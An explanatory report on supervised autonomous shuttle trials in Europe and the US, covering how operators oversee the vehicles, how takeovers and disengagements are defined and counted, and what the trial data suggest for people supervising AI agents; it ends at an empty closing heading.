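# What supervised autonomous shuttle trials show about human oversight

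## How a supervised shuttle drives and what its operator can do

An automated shuttle is a small electric bus that drives itself at low speed along a short, fixed route. It carries up to about fifteen people and has no steering wheel, brake pedal or accelerator. Two French companies, EasyMile and Navya, built most of the shuttles that cities have tried. EasyMile makes the EZ10, and Navya makes the Arma, later sold as the Autonom. In nearly all of these trials, a trained person rode in the vehicle, watched what it did, and stopped it or drove it by hand when the software could not continue. Trial reports call this person an attendant, a steward, a safety driver or a safety conductor, but the job is much the same, so this section uses "operator" for all of them.

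### Following a mapped line

Before a shuttle can carry anyone, engineers have to map its route. The US National Transportation Safety Board described the procedure for the Arma in *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada* (2019). During mapping, the vehicle's own sensors record kerbs, stop lines, signs, traffic signals and buildings, along with the slope and curve of the road. In service, the sensors continuously scan the same surroundings, and the software checks that each feature is where the map shows it.

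The software combines several measurements to locate the shuttle. Lidar measures the distances to surrounding objects by timing the reflections of laser pulses, and the software compares the resulting point cloud with the stored map. A satellite receiver supplies a position, which a reference station at a known location can correct to within centimetres. Another unit measures acceleration and rotation, and encoders count the wheels' turns so that the software can calculate how far the shuttle has moved. *CASSI Program Development* (Searcy and Good, 2025), the final report on North Carolina's shuttle programme, lists much the same equipment for the EZ10 and the Autonom. The main difference was that the EZ10 got its extra precision from lidar and upright reference panels, while the Autonom used an antenna installed on site.

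Lidar also detects obstacles. The Las Vegas Arma had eight lidar units with a range of about 40 metres in ideal conditions, and it was programmed to stop 3 metres short of anything in its path. *Automated Buses in Europe* (Hagenzieker, Boersma and colleagues, 2021) summarises earlier reviews reporting that shuttles stop for any object within a certain distance, whether it is a road user or a fixed object. Manufacturers advertised top speeds of 15 to 25 mph for the North Carolina shuttles, but Searcy and Good put the practical top speed at 12 mph (19 km/h), because a vehicle that may brake hard at any moment cannot safely go much faster.

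Stopping is the usual response to an internal fault as well. Strauß, Pinke and colleagues are engineers at Continental, a car-parts supplier that has built its own shuttles. In *A Pragmatic Approach to Safe Operation for Driverless Shuttles During Development*, they explain that a shuttle that fails below about 15 km/h can simply stop applying steering force and brake to a standstill. A faster vehicle needs a more elaborate response, such as a planned stop within its lane or on the hard shoulder. The rule "when in doubt, stop" is therefore workable partly because shuttles drive slowly.

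The map fixes the shuttle's path, and the software controls its speed and when it stops. The software does not choose another path around an obstacle. If a delivery van blocks the lane, the shuttle waits until the van leaves or the operator steers around it by hand, returns the shuttle to its path and turns the automation back on. The NTSB recorded this limit for the Arma, and Searcy and Good found it in both models that North Carolina tried.

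A fixed line lets engineers inspect the whole route in advance. Strauß and colleagues divide a route into segments, list the manoeuvres and road users to expect in each, and set precautions to match, such as a lower speed past parked cars that might hide a pedestrian. This method works only for a shuttle that isn't expected to leave its route.

### The conditions it is built for, and the level on the label

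An automated system's operational design domain is the roads, speeds, weather and traffic that engineers design it for. *Low-Speed Automated Vehicles (LSAVs) in Public Transportation* (Coyner, Blackmer and colleagues, 2021), a guide for US transit agencies, adds topography and time of day.

*Evaluation Tools for Low-Speed Automated Vehicle (LSAV) Transit Readiness of the Area* (Hong, Klauer and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the operating conditions from the user guide for the third-generation EZ10 shuttle. The shuttle can run in winds of up to 31 mph, at temperatures from 14 to 113 degrees Fahrenheit (−10 to 45 °C), on slopes of up to 15 per cent for a limited time, and through 0.4 inches of water at 12.4 mph. It can also run in heavy rain and fairly heavy snow, though either may slow or stop it. All the conditions concern weather, ground or load rather than traffic, so a street full of double-parked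 cars could meet them.

Regulators and trial organisers set further limits on where and when a shuttle could drive. Nevada's licence for the Las Vegas Arma excluded fog, snow, ice, highways, residential areas and complex urban environments, but allowed rain and darkness. The organisers chose a loop with only right turns to reduce conflicts with oncoming traffic. A trial's operating domain therefore depended on both the shuttle's capabilities and decisions by people who knew its weaknesses.

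Nearly every trial report uses the driving automation levels defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. They run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (all driving, in all conditions). At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a human watches the road the whole time and corrects the system when needed. At Level 3, "conditional driving automation", the system drives by itself under limited conditions, and the human may stop watching but must take over on request. At Level 4, the system drives by itself within its operational design domain and reaches a safe state without human help.

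EasyMile advertised the EZ10 as capable of Level 4 in certain domains. When a partnership of public bodies and companies began running one in Merrifield, Virginia, in 2020, the research team expected it to operate at Level 2. The partners had picked a route that met a real transport need, linking a metro station to a shopping district. It had more traffic and more complicated junctions than EasyMile's shuttles usually faced. Hong and colleagues concluded from seven months of data that the vehicle was not yet operating at Level 4 on moderately complex routes.

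Other reports place similar vehicles elsewhere on the scale. Coyner and colleagues class shuttles as Level 4. They write that the vehicles need no driver but typically carry an attendant to oversee safe operation. Searcy and Good describe their shuttle as conditional automation, which is Level 3, but they also make the operator responsible for monitoring it, and constant monitoring is a Level 2 duty.

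Some of this spread comes from the definitions. A level describes a system within its domain, so the same shuttle might reach Level 4 on a quiet campus loop and fall well short on a busy street. The operator's job depends on the street, whatever level the manufacturer advertises. The safest assumption is that operators worked at Level 2, watching all the time while the automation did most of the driving.

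### The operator's controls

Without a steering wheel to take hold of, an operator works through several separate devices. On the Las Vegas Arma they were these:

- A touch screen on the wall, which displayed the route and the state of the battery.
- Two emergency stop buttons beside the window opposite the doors. Pressing either one turned off the motor, applied three types of brake and switched on the hazard lights.
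- A hand-held controller, roughly like one for a video game. One button put the shuttle in manual mode. The operator could then steer, sound the horn, signal a turn, work the doors or apply the emergency brake. Letting go of the main control button also triggered the emergency brake, so the shuttle could not keep rolling if the operator dropped the device. Pressing two buttons together restored autonomous mode.
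- An intercom button that connected the operator to Navya's control centre in Lyon, France.

Even an ordinary departure was a shared act. The operator started autonomous operation, and the system then determined when it was safe to leave.

An operator could stop the shuttle with one press, but moving it out of the way meant getting hold of the controller, changing to manual mode and steering. An operator with only a second or two to act could do little except stop. Keolis, the transport company that ran the Las Vegas service, did not intend manual mode for emergencies. Its operators kept the controller in a closed compartment until a collision on the first day of passenger service led the company to change its policy. Staff in Lyon could follow the shuttle's data and video at any hour, but they did not drive it remotely because network delay made that unsafe.

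A shuttle's designers decided how much authority its operator had over the software. In a prototype that Continental built on a heavily modified EZ10, Strauß and colleagues let the operator's commands overrule all others. They also estimated how long a person needs to notice a hazard, decide and act, and used that time to calculate the minimum distances the shuttle had to keep from objects.

The engineers acknowledged that a sudden jerk may leave a standing operator unable to reach the emergency button. They also expected the operator to be somewhat distracted and slower to react if the system works well. In such cases the vehicle has to reach a safe state by itself. These are expectations, not measurements, but they come from people who were relying on the operator as a safeguard.

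### Why the permits put a person on board

US federal safety standards were written for vehicles with a human driver, and several cover the driver's controls, mirrors and brakes. A shuttle without a steering wheel or pedals cannot meet them all. Trial organisers therefore applied to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for permission to import each shuttle temporarily for research and demonstration. In North Carolina, the permission covered one route, at no more than 12 mph.

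In return, the applicants offered, among other things, to have an operator on board. For Las Vegas, Keolis told NHTSA that a fully trained driver would be in the vehicle whenever it ran and able to take control. NHTSA added its own conditions, including a report within 24 hours of any crash, near miss or difficult case that the system could not handle without modification.

Trial organisers sometimes required more supervision than state law did. Michigan amended its vehicle code in December 2016 so that the operator no longer had to be inside the vehicle. Mcity, a public-private partnership at the University of Michigan, launched two Navya shuttles on campus in June 2018 and still kept a person on board at all times, citing safety. In 2017, a few months before the Las Vegas service began, Nevada's legislature also voted to allow vehicles with nobody at the controls, but Navya, the city and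 the motoring association AAA, which sponsored the trial, insisted on an operator.

In Europe, too, driverless trials depended entirely on exception permits until Germany passed the first law for Level 4 vehicles, according to Strauß and colleagues. Even with that law in place, *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction* (2026), which covers eight German studies with an EasyMile shuttle and an automated car, describes a safety operator as a legal requirement. Hagenzieker and colleagues found that a person on board was mandatory in every European project except the ParkShuttle in Rotterdam, which steers by magnets in the roadway of a closed track. Two private trials, in Oslo and Salzburg, also ran without one. The requirement was mainly for safety, because the technology was still under development, but some passengers also wanted a steward on board.

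Hagenzieker and colleagues also argue that legislation, more than technical feasibility, kept European shuttles slow and their routes short. If the law alone kept operators on board, their presence was largely a formality, and the trials have little to teach about oversight. But American studies suggest that, at least on public streets with other traffic, the shuttles needed the operators their permits required. Searcy and Good concluded that the shuttles needed an operator to move correctly and safely, and Hong and colleagues found that operators regularly had to step in.

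US rules have since loosened. Until 2025, only foreign-built vehicles could use this exemption programme. In August 2025, NHTSA granted Zoox, a driverless-vehicle company, the first exemption for American-built vehicles. NHTSA's exemption letter permits help from trained remote assistants and speeds of up to 45 mph in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. In the earlier shuttle trials, the person who could help was normally inside the vehicle.

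### The size of the record

The Delft University of Technology inventory by Hagenzieker and colleagues lists 131 European pilots in 20 countries up to early 2021, including 34 in France and 12 each in Germany and Norway. Activity peaked in 2018 and 2019. The EZ10 shuttle was used in 61 of the pilots and the Arma in 38. Of the pilots that reported an average operating speed, 78 per cent averaged below 21 km/h, and nearly half of those that reported a route length had routes shorter than 1.5 kilometres. Only 44 of the 131 pilots had detailed documentation, so the evidence comes mainly from a minority of them. In the United States, the Las Vegas pilot of 2017 and 2018 was the first to run a shuttle in live traffic and open it to the public. It ran for 1,515 hours and carried 32,827 riders. Coyner and colleagues had assembled 17 US case studies by 2021, and North Carolina ran four pilots of several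 weeks each between 2020 and 2023.

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that edits and runs code, to carry out tasks of many steps with limited human direction. Like shuttle operators, the people who supervise agents watch the work, approve some steps before they happen, and stop the system or take over when it goes wrong. Researchers and operating companies logged these actions in shuttle trials on public roads, in some trials for months. What can people who supervise agents learn from these logs?

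## What counts as an intervention

Trial organisers counted different things under similar names, so their totals cannot be compared until it is clear what each log includes.

An intervention, in the widest sense, is any human act that changes what an automated system is doing or allows it to continue, such as pressing a stop button, steering around a parked car or approving a departure. A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual mode, which either the human or the vehicle can start. The two overlap only partly, since approving a departure does not change the mode, and a fault can take a shuttle out of automated mode before anyone touches the controls.

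The Merrifield trial in Fairfax County, Virginia, supplies the most exact definitions for shuttles. Hong and colleagues took the events that EasyMile listed in its monthly disengagement reports, matched them with video from five cameras on the shuttle, and sorted most of them into three types:

- In an automatic emergency stop, the shuttle's own safety system brakes hard to a standstill. Deceleration averaged 0.3 g (three-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity), enough to slide an unbelted passenger off a seat. Coders called a stop valid if the video showed an obstacle or threat, and invalid if it showed no good reason, or only something like blowing leaves or a lump of snow.
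- In a soft stop, the operator brings the shuttle to a gentler halt, at about 0.05 g, often to avoid an automatic emergency stop.
- In a circumvention, the operator takes manual control and steers around something in the shuttle's path, typically after one of the two kinds of stop.

From the shuttle's maximum speed of 12 mph, a stop at 0.3 g takes about 5 metres and a soft stop at 0.05 g takes about 29 metres. An operator can therefore bring the shuttle to a full stop softly only for something noticed well in advance.

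A vehicle is in a deadlock when it has stopped safely but cannot determine how to continue without help. A confirmation is a planned pause at which the vehicle waits for the operator to approve its next move.

Three questions separate these events: who started it, was anyone in danger, and could the system have gone on alone?

| Event | Who starts it? | Is anyone in danger? | Could the system go on alone? |
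|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency stop | The vehicle | Sometimes | Sometimes, once the path is clear |
| Soft stop | The operator | Not necessarily; the aim may be passengers' comfort | Often, though perhaps with a harder stop |
| Circumvention | The operator | Not necessarily | Not until the obstacle moves |
| Deadlock | The vehicle stops, and a human gets it moving | Not immediately | No |
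| Confirmation | The designers, in advance | No | Possibly, but it waits by design |
| Disengagement | Either | Depends on the case | Depends on the case |

An analyst can usually tell from a log who started an event, but needs video or a witness to judge how dangerous it was. What would have happened if the human had not stepped in can only be estimated, using recordings of what the software had detected and what it was planning to do.

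### The Munich field test

In *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) at the Technical University of Munich made that estimate for every takeover in a four-day test. They tested a research van, not a shuttle. The van was a Volkswagen Multivan with added cameras and lidar, running an adapted version of the open-source driving software Autoware Universe, and it typically travelled at 80 to 100 km/h on the highway part of its route. We can therefore learn little from its takeover rate about a shuttle at walking or cycling speed. The team's method of classifying takeovers is more widely useful.

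The tests took place on consecutive days in September 2025, on a fixed suburban route of up to 9.9 km with 13 traffic lights, two roundabouts and one left turn across oncoming traffic. Each ride had a safety driver at the wheel, a software operator who started and monitored the system, and a remote operator who could disengage or guide the van. Over 26 rides, the van drove itself for 236 km and 378 minutes with 30 disengagements, or one every 7.9 km (4.76 an hour). Six rides had none, and no ride had more than three. The remote operator initiated five of the 30 disengagements, each time to free the van from a deadlock.

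Seegert and colleagues counted a disengagement only when a safety driver or remote operator made an unplanned switch to manual control to change the van's steering or speed. This rule excludes planned exits from autonomous mode and faults at start-up. It also means that a human started every disengagement in the study. The researchers explain that the van could not detect when it was outside its operating limits, so it could not signal for help.

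An expert then went through the recordings and gave each event a cause and one of five classes. The paper marks the classes by colour on a chart without printing totals, but its descriptions of the cases add up as follows:

- **Critical safety failure:** without the intervention, an accident was highly probable. **Precautionary:** the system was misbehaving for a time but would probably have recovered. These two classes together account for 13 events, at least three of them critical.
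- **Regulatory violation:** the driver stepped in only to prevent a breach of traffic law, with no immediate physical danger. There were three.
- **Operational deadlock:** there were eight.
- **False positive:** the driver acted out of caution or discomfort while the system was operating safely and legally. There were six.

The three plainly critical events were technical breakdowns. Twice the link between the software and the vehicle failed while the van was steering, and it nearly hit the edge of the road. Once the van's estimate of its position drifted by about 2 metres on the highway. In eight of the other ten critical or precautionary events, the software lost track of an object it had already detected. In one of these cases the object was a bus directly ahead, and the van began to accelerate toward it. The remaining two events involved other traffic hidden from view, such as an oncoming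 car behind a bus.

Six of the eight deadlocks came from vehicles standing in the van's lane. The software could not distinguish a short queue at a traffic light from a row of parked cars, so it stayed behind both. Another deadlock occurred when the van failed to recognise a green light, and the last when the link to the vehicle failed while it was waiting at a signal. In all three regulatory violations, the software misread a red light as either green or off.

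Seegert and colleagues attribute the false positives, which make up 20 per cent of disengagements, to over-cautious humans. Five happened as the van approached an object it had detected, and one happened at a traffic-light stop line. The researchers blame a lack of trust and the limited information the van gave its driver about how confident the system was.

The label "over-cautious" is applied in hindsight, though. The van lost track of objects eight times in four days, and a driver approaching a stationary car could not know whether the software was still tracking it. Braking early may have been the right policy even if it was unnecessary on those five occasions. Seegert and colleagues acknowledge that the classes are subjective and that recordings alone leave out what the drivers perceived. They suggest debriefing drivers and adding objective measures, such as the time left before a collision.

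### California's disengagement reports

Far more research uses data from California, where companies testing automated vehicles had to report their disengagements every year to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Studies of these reports found rates that varied 15,000-fold, from 0.0002 to 3 disengagements per mile, according to the literature review by Seegert and colleagues. Differences between vehicles and roads must explain some of this variation. But critics have long objected that companies report inconsistently, that the definition of a disengagement is ambiguous, and that the reports give too little technical detail to trace a cause.

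The California Code of Regulations, under *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode either because a failure of the technology was detected or because safe operation required the test driver to "take immediate manual control". The second condition is ambiguous because it depends on judgement, and the vehicle's manufacturer made that judgement. A company could leave out a takeover if it decided afterwards that the car would have driven safely without one, while a more cautious competitor reported the same kind of event.

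In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for revising the regulations, the California DMV later described the old requirement more broadly, as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". All 30 Munich events would count under that description. A narrow reading of the code would exclude the six false positives and perhaps also the six deadlocks behind standing vehicles.

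California has now abandoned the measure. The DMV concluded that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". In April 2026, California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules that focus on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. A test driver's takeover is now reportable as a system failure only if the driver is responding to a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from reliably doing its share of the driving.

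Stakeholders had asked for this change to spare companies from reporting routine deactivations. The narrower category is probably a better measure of safety, but it leaves out routine takeovers and so understates how much work the human does.

### One parked van in three logs

San Francisco's shuttle trial on Treasure Island used a different definition. The Treasure Island Mobility Management Agency's *The Loop Final Evaluation Report* (2024) defines a disengagement as an instance in which the vehicle leaves autonomous mode and requests manual operation from the operator on board. The agency adds that this is "not inherently a safety issue".

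If a delivery van double-parks on a shuttle's route, the number of events the trial logs depends on what happens next and on whose definitions it uses.

| What happens | San Francisco | Fairfax | Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shuttle brakes hard and cannot continue, so the operator steers around the van | One disengagement | Two events: an automatic emergency stop and a circumvention | One disengagement, classed as a deadlock |
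| The operator notices the van early, stops gently and steers around it | One or none | Two events: a soft stop and a circumvention | One disengagement, whose class depends on the annotator |
| The shuttle brakes hard, but the van leaves before the operator takes over | None, if the shuttle stays in autonomous mode | One automatic emergency stop | None |
| Vans always park there, so the operator takes over at a point planned in advance | One or none | One circumvention | None, because the exit was planned |

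The "one or none" entries come from a mismatch in the San Francisco definitions. In the general definition, the vehicle starts the disengagement, but the descriptions of individual causes require only that something blocked the shuttle and the attendant drove around it by hand. If the attendant does this before the shuttle has signaled for help, the event counts as a disengagement under the descriptions but not under the general definition.

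The recorded cause of an intervention is no more certain than the count. The Treasure Island Mobility Management Agency has separate categories for a vehicle close to the shuttle's path, an object within the path and a blocked stop. A double-parked van could fall under any of them, depending on where it stood and who filled in the form.

The double entry in Fairfax is useful because it separates the stop, which passengers feel, from the steering, which takes up the operator's time. It also means that the total number of Fairfax events should not be compared with the number of disengagements in San Francisco, because Fairfax would have twice as many events even if the obstacle, the delay and the operator's work were identical in both places.

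A definition can also be narrow for a good reason. In *Learning from Disengagements*, Hans and Adamy (2025) studied 25 people learning to drive cars in Las Vegas from a remote control station, with a safety driver in each car. To measure how the trainees improved, Hans and Adamy counted only takeovers caused by a trainee's own error, excluding technical failures and other road users' misbehaviour. They analysed 183 such takeovers over more than 14,000 km. The double-parked van would appear in their data only if a trainee handled it badly, so their takeover rate cannot be compared with one from a trial that counts every blocked lane.

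### Whether an intervention is evidence of danger

Most takeovers in Munich did not prevent an accident, though people often read takeovers that way. Of the 30 events, 17 were deadlocks (eight), false positives (six) or regulatory violations (three), classes that by definition involve no immediate physical danger. In some of the other 13, the van would probably have recovered by itself. These are small numbers from one route and one set of judgements. Some of the judgements are also generous, since a van about to run a red light does create immediate danger if someone is crossing.

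Planned confirmations fit the claim even less well, because designers decide how many there are. If a shuttle has to wait for approval at ten crossings, its operator intervenes ten times a lap whether the streets are empty or crowded. Removing five of the pauses would halve that number but would not, by itself, make the route safer. But a confirmation would not count as an intervention under any of the three trials' definitions, because the vehicle neither brakes in an emergency nor hands over the driving.

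Drivers also take over for reasons that have little to do with risk. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) reports interviews with 103 Tesla owners about the cars' driver-assistance systems. Some had switched the system off because they expected it to fail, but others did so because they were in a hurry, enjoyed driving, saw that a passenger was uncomfortable or felt embarrassed by how the car drove in front of other motorists. The system also sometimes switched itself off when it detected that the driver was inattentive, so even a disengagement that the vehicle starts may have nothing to do with the road. The interviewees were private drivers recruited largely from online Tesla communities, not trained operators, but shuttle operators also have passengers to consider.

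There is still reason to investigate harmless interventions, because they can point to faults that would be dangerous in another situation. The Munich van passed 312 of 316 traffic lights without a disengagement. In three of the four failures it misread a red light, and in the fourth it did not recognise a green one. A missed green light leaves the van waiting, which is recorded as a deadlock, while a missed red light can send it into crossing traffic. Both errors show the same weakness, and one was harmless only because the light the van missed was green.

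An intervention is better evidence that the system had reached a limit, or that the human believed it had, than that anyone was in danger. It also takes up someone's time, and the type of event affects where that person has to be. In Munich, five of the eight deadlocks could wait for the remote operator, but when the link to the vehicle failed in the middle of a turn, someone had to be at the wheel.

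## How often operators intervened

The shuttles on Treasure Island averaged nearly three hours of service between disengagements, compared with 27 minutes at the Wright Brothers National Memorial in North Carolina. Both services followed routes of about 1.5 miles at an average speed of around 5 mph. The gap partly reflects how well the vehicles coped, but it may also reflect how people counted disengagements.

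### The trials that published counts

Searcy and Good give disengagement figures for three of North Carolina's pilots, each with a single shuttle. An EZ10 ran at the Wright Brothers memorial for 13 weeks in 2021. In 2023, a Navya Autonom ran for 13 weeks in Bond Park in Cary, and another pilot used the same model for 23 weeks at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. The pandemic cut short a fourth pilot, at North Carolina State University, and Searcy and Good list its disengagement count as unavailable.

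The Treasure Island Mobility Management Agency reports on four months of service in 2023, with one or two Navya shuttles running at a time. In Yellowstone National Park, two Olli shuttles, made by the American company Local Motors, served one route and then another in the summer of 2021.

| Trial | Disengagements | Hours of service | Trips or distance | Share of time in automated mode | Disengagements per hour |
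|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright Brothers memorial | 620 | 279.0 | 809 trips | 87.0% | 2.22 |
| Cary | 179 | 331.3 | 494 trips | 98.3% | 0.54 |
| UNC Charlotte | 267 | 625.4 | 825 trips | 91.0% | 0.43 |
| Treasure Island | 358 | 1,050 | 1,973 trips, 3,015 miles | – | 0.34 |
| Yellowstone, lodge route (four days) | 170 | 72 | – | – | 2.36 |
| Yellowstone, campground route (four days) | 27 | 72 | – | – | 0.38 |
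| Koppl, Austria (2017) | No count published | – | 240 trips, 212 miles | – | – |

Yellowstone has only four days per route because a system error destroyed the disengagement data for June. The surviving records, from July and August, contain 478 disengagements. Dividing that number by the 1,084 hours the shuttles ran all summer would give 0.44 per hour, which is too low because those hours include June. The rows above use days on which both shuttles ran their full nine-hour schedule.

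Utah ran an EZ10 at eight sites over 17 months. The executive summary by UDOT, the state's transport department, reports 6,878 riders but gives no disengagement total. Searcy and Good list "frequent disengagements for human control" among that trial's findings, a description that gives no rate.

The three trials with Navya shuttles are the easiest to compare because the same company, Beep, ran all of them, and the reports from Cary and Treasure Island use many of the same labels for the causes of disengagements. Rates across the three trials fall within a fairly narrow range, from 0.34 to 0.54 disengagements per hour.

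The Wright Brothers rate is at least four times as high as any of these, but EasyMile ran that service with the transport company Transdev and may have counted differently. In Fairfax, EasyMile's disengagement reports included emergency stops and soft stops as well as circumventions. USDOT (2022), a US Department of Transportation summary of a shuttle evaluation, describes reports with the same three types of event. Its definitions of emergency stops and soft stops are broader than the Fairfax researchers' because they include stops triggered by either the operator or the vehicle. If EasyMile used this format at the Wright Brothers memorial, a single obstacle could have been counted twice, as in Fairfax. Even if every obstacle was counted twice, there would have been 310 obstacles in 279 hours, or 1.1 per hour, about twice the rate in Cary. Stops that needed no manual driving could account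 for some of the remaining difference.

At Yellowstone, the disengagement rate depended heavily on the route. Both routes had the same vehicles, operating company and season, yet the hourly rate was six times as high on the lodge route as on the campground route. More of the lodge route ran through parking areas, where cars and pedestrians move unpredictably, while the campground route had more open road. Timing may also explain some of the difference, because the four campground days came in the second half of August, when staff had had several more weeks to trim vegetation and learn how the shuttles behaved. Even so, a disengagement rate describes a shuttle on a particular route, and a company could lower its rate considerably by choosing an easier one.

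### Per hour, per mile or per passenger

The Treasure Island shuttles disengaged 0.12 times per mile and 0.34 times per hour. The Munich research van disengaged 0.20 times per mile and 4.76 times per hour. The van therefore disengaged 1.7 times as often by distance and 14 times as often by time.

Most of this difference comes from speed. The van averaged about 23 mph while driving itself, so it met more junctions, parked cars and traffic lights in an hour than a shuttle could. The studies also counted hours differently. The Munich team counted only the time the van drove itself, whereas the Treasure Island agency counted hours of service, which include waiting at stops.

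The agency's speed measurements allow a rough correction. Between stops, the shuttles averaged 5.0 mph in the first month and 4.4 mph in the last. At the speeds recorded for each month, 3,015 miles would take about 650 hours, so the shuttles probably stood at stops for most of the other 400. Counting only the 650 hours raises the Treasure Island rate to 0.55 per hour, which makes the Munich van's rate about 9 times as high instead of 14. The two studies also define disengagements differently, so even the corrected comparison is only approximate.

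Counting disengagements per mile is better for judging how well the software handles a road, because waiting at a stop tests very little. For planning an operator's shift, the rate per hour of service is more useful, because the operator is also on duty while the shuttle waits. Disengagements averaged about one every 2 hours and 56 minutes on Treasure Island, one every 2 hours and 21 minutes in Charlotte, and one every 1 hour and 51 minutes in Cary. The actual intervals would have been uneven, with several disengagements close together on a day of roadworks and perhaps none on a quiet day.

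Counting disengagements per passenger changes the order completely. Charlotte had one disengagement for every 2.1 passengers, Treasure Island one for every 3.3, the Wright Brothers memorial one for every 5.5 and Cary one for every 9.6. Charlotte had the highest rate because its shuttle carried only 565 people in 23 weeks, on a campus that already had buses. This rate might matter to a transit agency comparing an operator's work with the number of passengers served. It is almost useless for judging the automation, since the same shuttle would have had a lower rate with more people on board.

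The North Carolina results do not include total mileage, but if each trip covered the route once, there were roughly 0.51 disengagements per mile at the Wright Brothers memorial, 0.23 in Cary and 0.15 in Charlotte. The hourly rates follow the same order, but Cary's rate was 54 per cent higher than Charlotte's per mile and 26 per cent higher per hour, because Charlotte's shuttle covered more miles in each hour of service.

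### Time in automated mode is a separate measure

Cary's shuttle had more disengagements per hour than Charlotte's, even though it spent a much smaller share of its time in manual mode. It was in automated mode 98.3 per cent of the time, compared with 91.0 per cent for Charlotte's.

The two results are compatible because a disengagement can last ten seconds or half an hour. If the shuttle disengages *r* times per hour and each spell of manual driving lasts *d* hours on average, then

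share of time in manual mode = *r* × *d*

The published figures imply an average duration of manual operation per disengagement for each trial. In Cary, 1.7 per cent of 331.3 hours is 5.6 hours of manual operation, or just under 2 minutes for each of the 179 disengagements. The same calculation gives 3.5 minutes at the Wright Brothers memorial and almost 13 minutes in Charlotte.

These durations are estimates that assume the percentages apply to all hours of service and that every spell of manual operation began with a recorded disengagement. If the Wright Brothers total includes stops without any manual driving, the true average there was longer than 3.5 minutes. In Charlotte, the typical takeover may have been shorter than the 13-minute average, because a few long spells, such as an afternoon without a usable positioning signal, could have raised that average.

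The difference between the hourly rates in Cary and Charlotte is fairly small, and chance may explain part of it. If disengagements were independent, a gap of this size would be unusual but not extraordinary. But they tend to cluster, because a fault that recurs all day produces many entries, and clustering makes chance differences larger. The difference in average duration is much harder to attribute to chance.

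The 98.3 per cent figure also comes from the operating company, Beep, according to the North Carolina Department of Transportation's *CASSI in Cary’s Bond Park* (2023). Beep's weekly reports combined data from the shuttle's computer with entries the attendant made by hand. Town staff checked the reports each week for duplicates, outliers and inconsistencies, which would catch a mistyped number but not an event that nobody entered.

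A high automated share does not necessarily mean a light workload. If one shuttle needs a single six-minute takeover every hour and another needs twelve takeovers of 30 seconds each, both spend 90 per cent of their time in automated mode. The first operator has long undisturbed periods between longer tasks, while the second is interrupted every five minutes and can hardly do anything else. The share can also rise while a shuttle waits at a stop with the automation switched on.

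### Approvals that no one counted

The totals so far leave out confirmations, the planned pauses for an operator's approval. In Cary, the shuttle stopped at every stop sign and before every left turn where it had to yield to oncoming traffic. According to NCDOT, it proceeded only after the attendant had checked that the road was clear and pressed a button on a touch screen.

These approvals probably outnumbered disengagements. If only one place on the Cary loop needed approval, attendants would have pressed the button 494 times in 494 trips, compared with 179 disengagements. For an earlier attempt at the pilot, the town had written a tablet application that let attendants record emergency stops, their own interventions and passenger numbers. The town did not use it because Beep preferred its existing procedures.

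The trial in Koppl, a village near Salzburg, gives a better idea of how frequent approvals could be. A non-profit research institute tested a Navya Arma there from April to November 2017, on a 1.4-kilometre road between the village centre and a main bus route. The shuttle completed 240 drives, covered 341 kilometres and carried 874 passengers. Navya did not give the institute access to the shuttle's driving data, so the results are based on operators' reports. After each drive, operators filled in a form about any problems and how they had solved them, but the published results do not include a count of interventions.

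The shuttle needed its operator's approval to turn left across traffic, to enter a priority road from a side road and to leave a bus stop. A round trip on the full route was 2.8 kilometres and passed two intermediate bus stops in each direction. If the shuttle stopped at all four, the operator gave at least four approvals per round trip, or about 2.3 per mile. That is nearly 20 times the rate of disengagements per mile on Treasure Island, before adding any approvals for left turns or parked cars. The figure is an estimate based on the route's layout, but even if the shuttle skipped half the stops, approvals would have been far more frequent than the disengagements recorded elsewhere.

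Tests in Koppl continued until 2023 with shuttles from several manufacturers, bringing the total to 668 drives and 1,136 kilometres. By then, shuttles could enter and leave bus stops under the priority rules, but an operator still had to confirm left turns across oncoming traffic. The published account of those years again describes the interventions but gives no count of them.

This gap matters for estimating an operator's workload. A single shuttle service can have a disengagement every two or three hours and an approval every few minutes. A table of disengagements leaves out the approvals, so it suggests that the operator does almost nothing but watch, when the job can also involve a steady series of small decisions, most of them easy.

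### Month by month on Treasure Island

Monthly operator interventions on Treasure Island rose from 36 to 101 to 137 and then fell to 84. The shuttles covered very different distances each month, mainly because a collision stopped the service for more than two weeks in the first, so these totals alone don't show whether the service got worse and then recovered.

| Month of service | Disengagements | Miles | Per 100 miles | Per hour of service |
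|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 36 | 355 | 10.1 | 0.30 |
| Second | 101 | 932 | 10.8 | 0.31 |
| Third | 137 | 911 | 15.0 | 0.43 |
| Fourth | 84 | 817 | 10.3 | 0.30 |

Disengagements nearly tripled from the first month to the second, almost entirely because of the greater distance driven. At the first month's rate, the second month's 932 miles would have produced about 95 disengagements, and the actual number was 101. The third month's rate was about 40 per cent higher than that of the other three months combined. Random variation would rarely produce an increase of that size, and the agency links part of it to roadworks in early November.

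The early end of service explains only a small part of the drop in disengagements in the fourth month, although the Treasure Island Mobility Management Agency attributes the drop to it. Mileage fell by 10 per cent between the third and fourth months, while disengagements fell by 39 per cent. At the third month's rate, the fourth month would have had about 123 disengagements, not 84. The shorter month therefore accounts for about 14 of the 53 fewer disengagements, and a return to the earlier rate accounts for the rest.

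The agency also suggests that more frequent disengagements may have slowed the shuttles, whose average speed fell every month. But in the fourth month, speed fell from 4.56 to 4.42 mph even though disengagements became less frequent, so something else must have slowed the shuttles, at least in that month.

The rates also show no lasting improvement. After four months of repairs, retraining and practice, the shuttles disengaged as often per mile as they had at the start. The first month's rate is based on only 36 events, so random variation could hide a modest change in either direction. Things the rate doesn't measure may also have improved, such as the smoothness of takeovers or the length of delays.

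### How little a trial without injuries can prove

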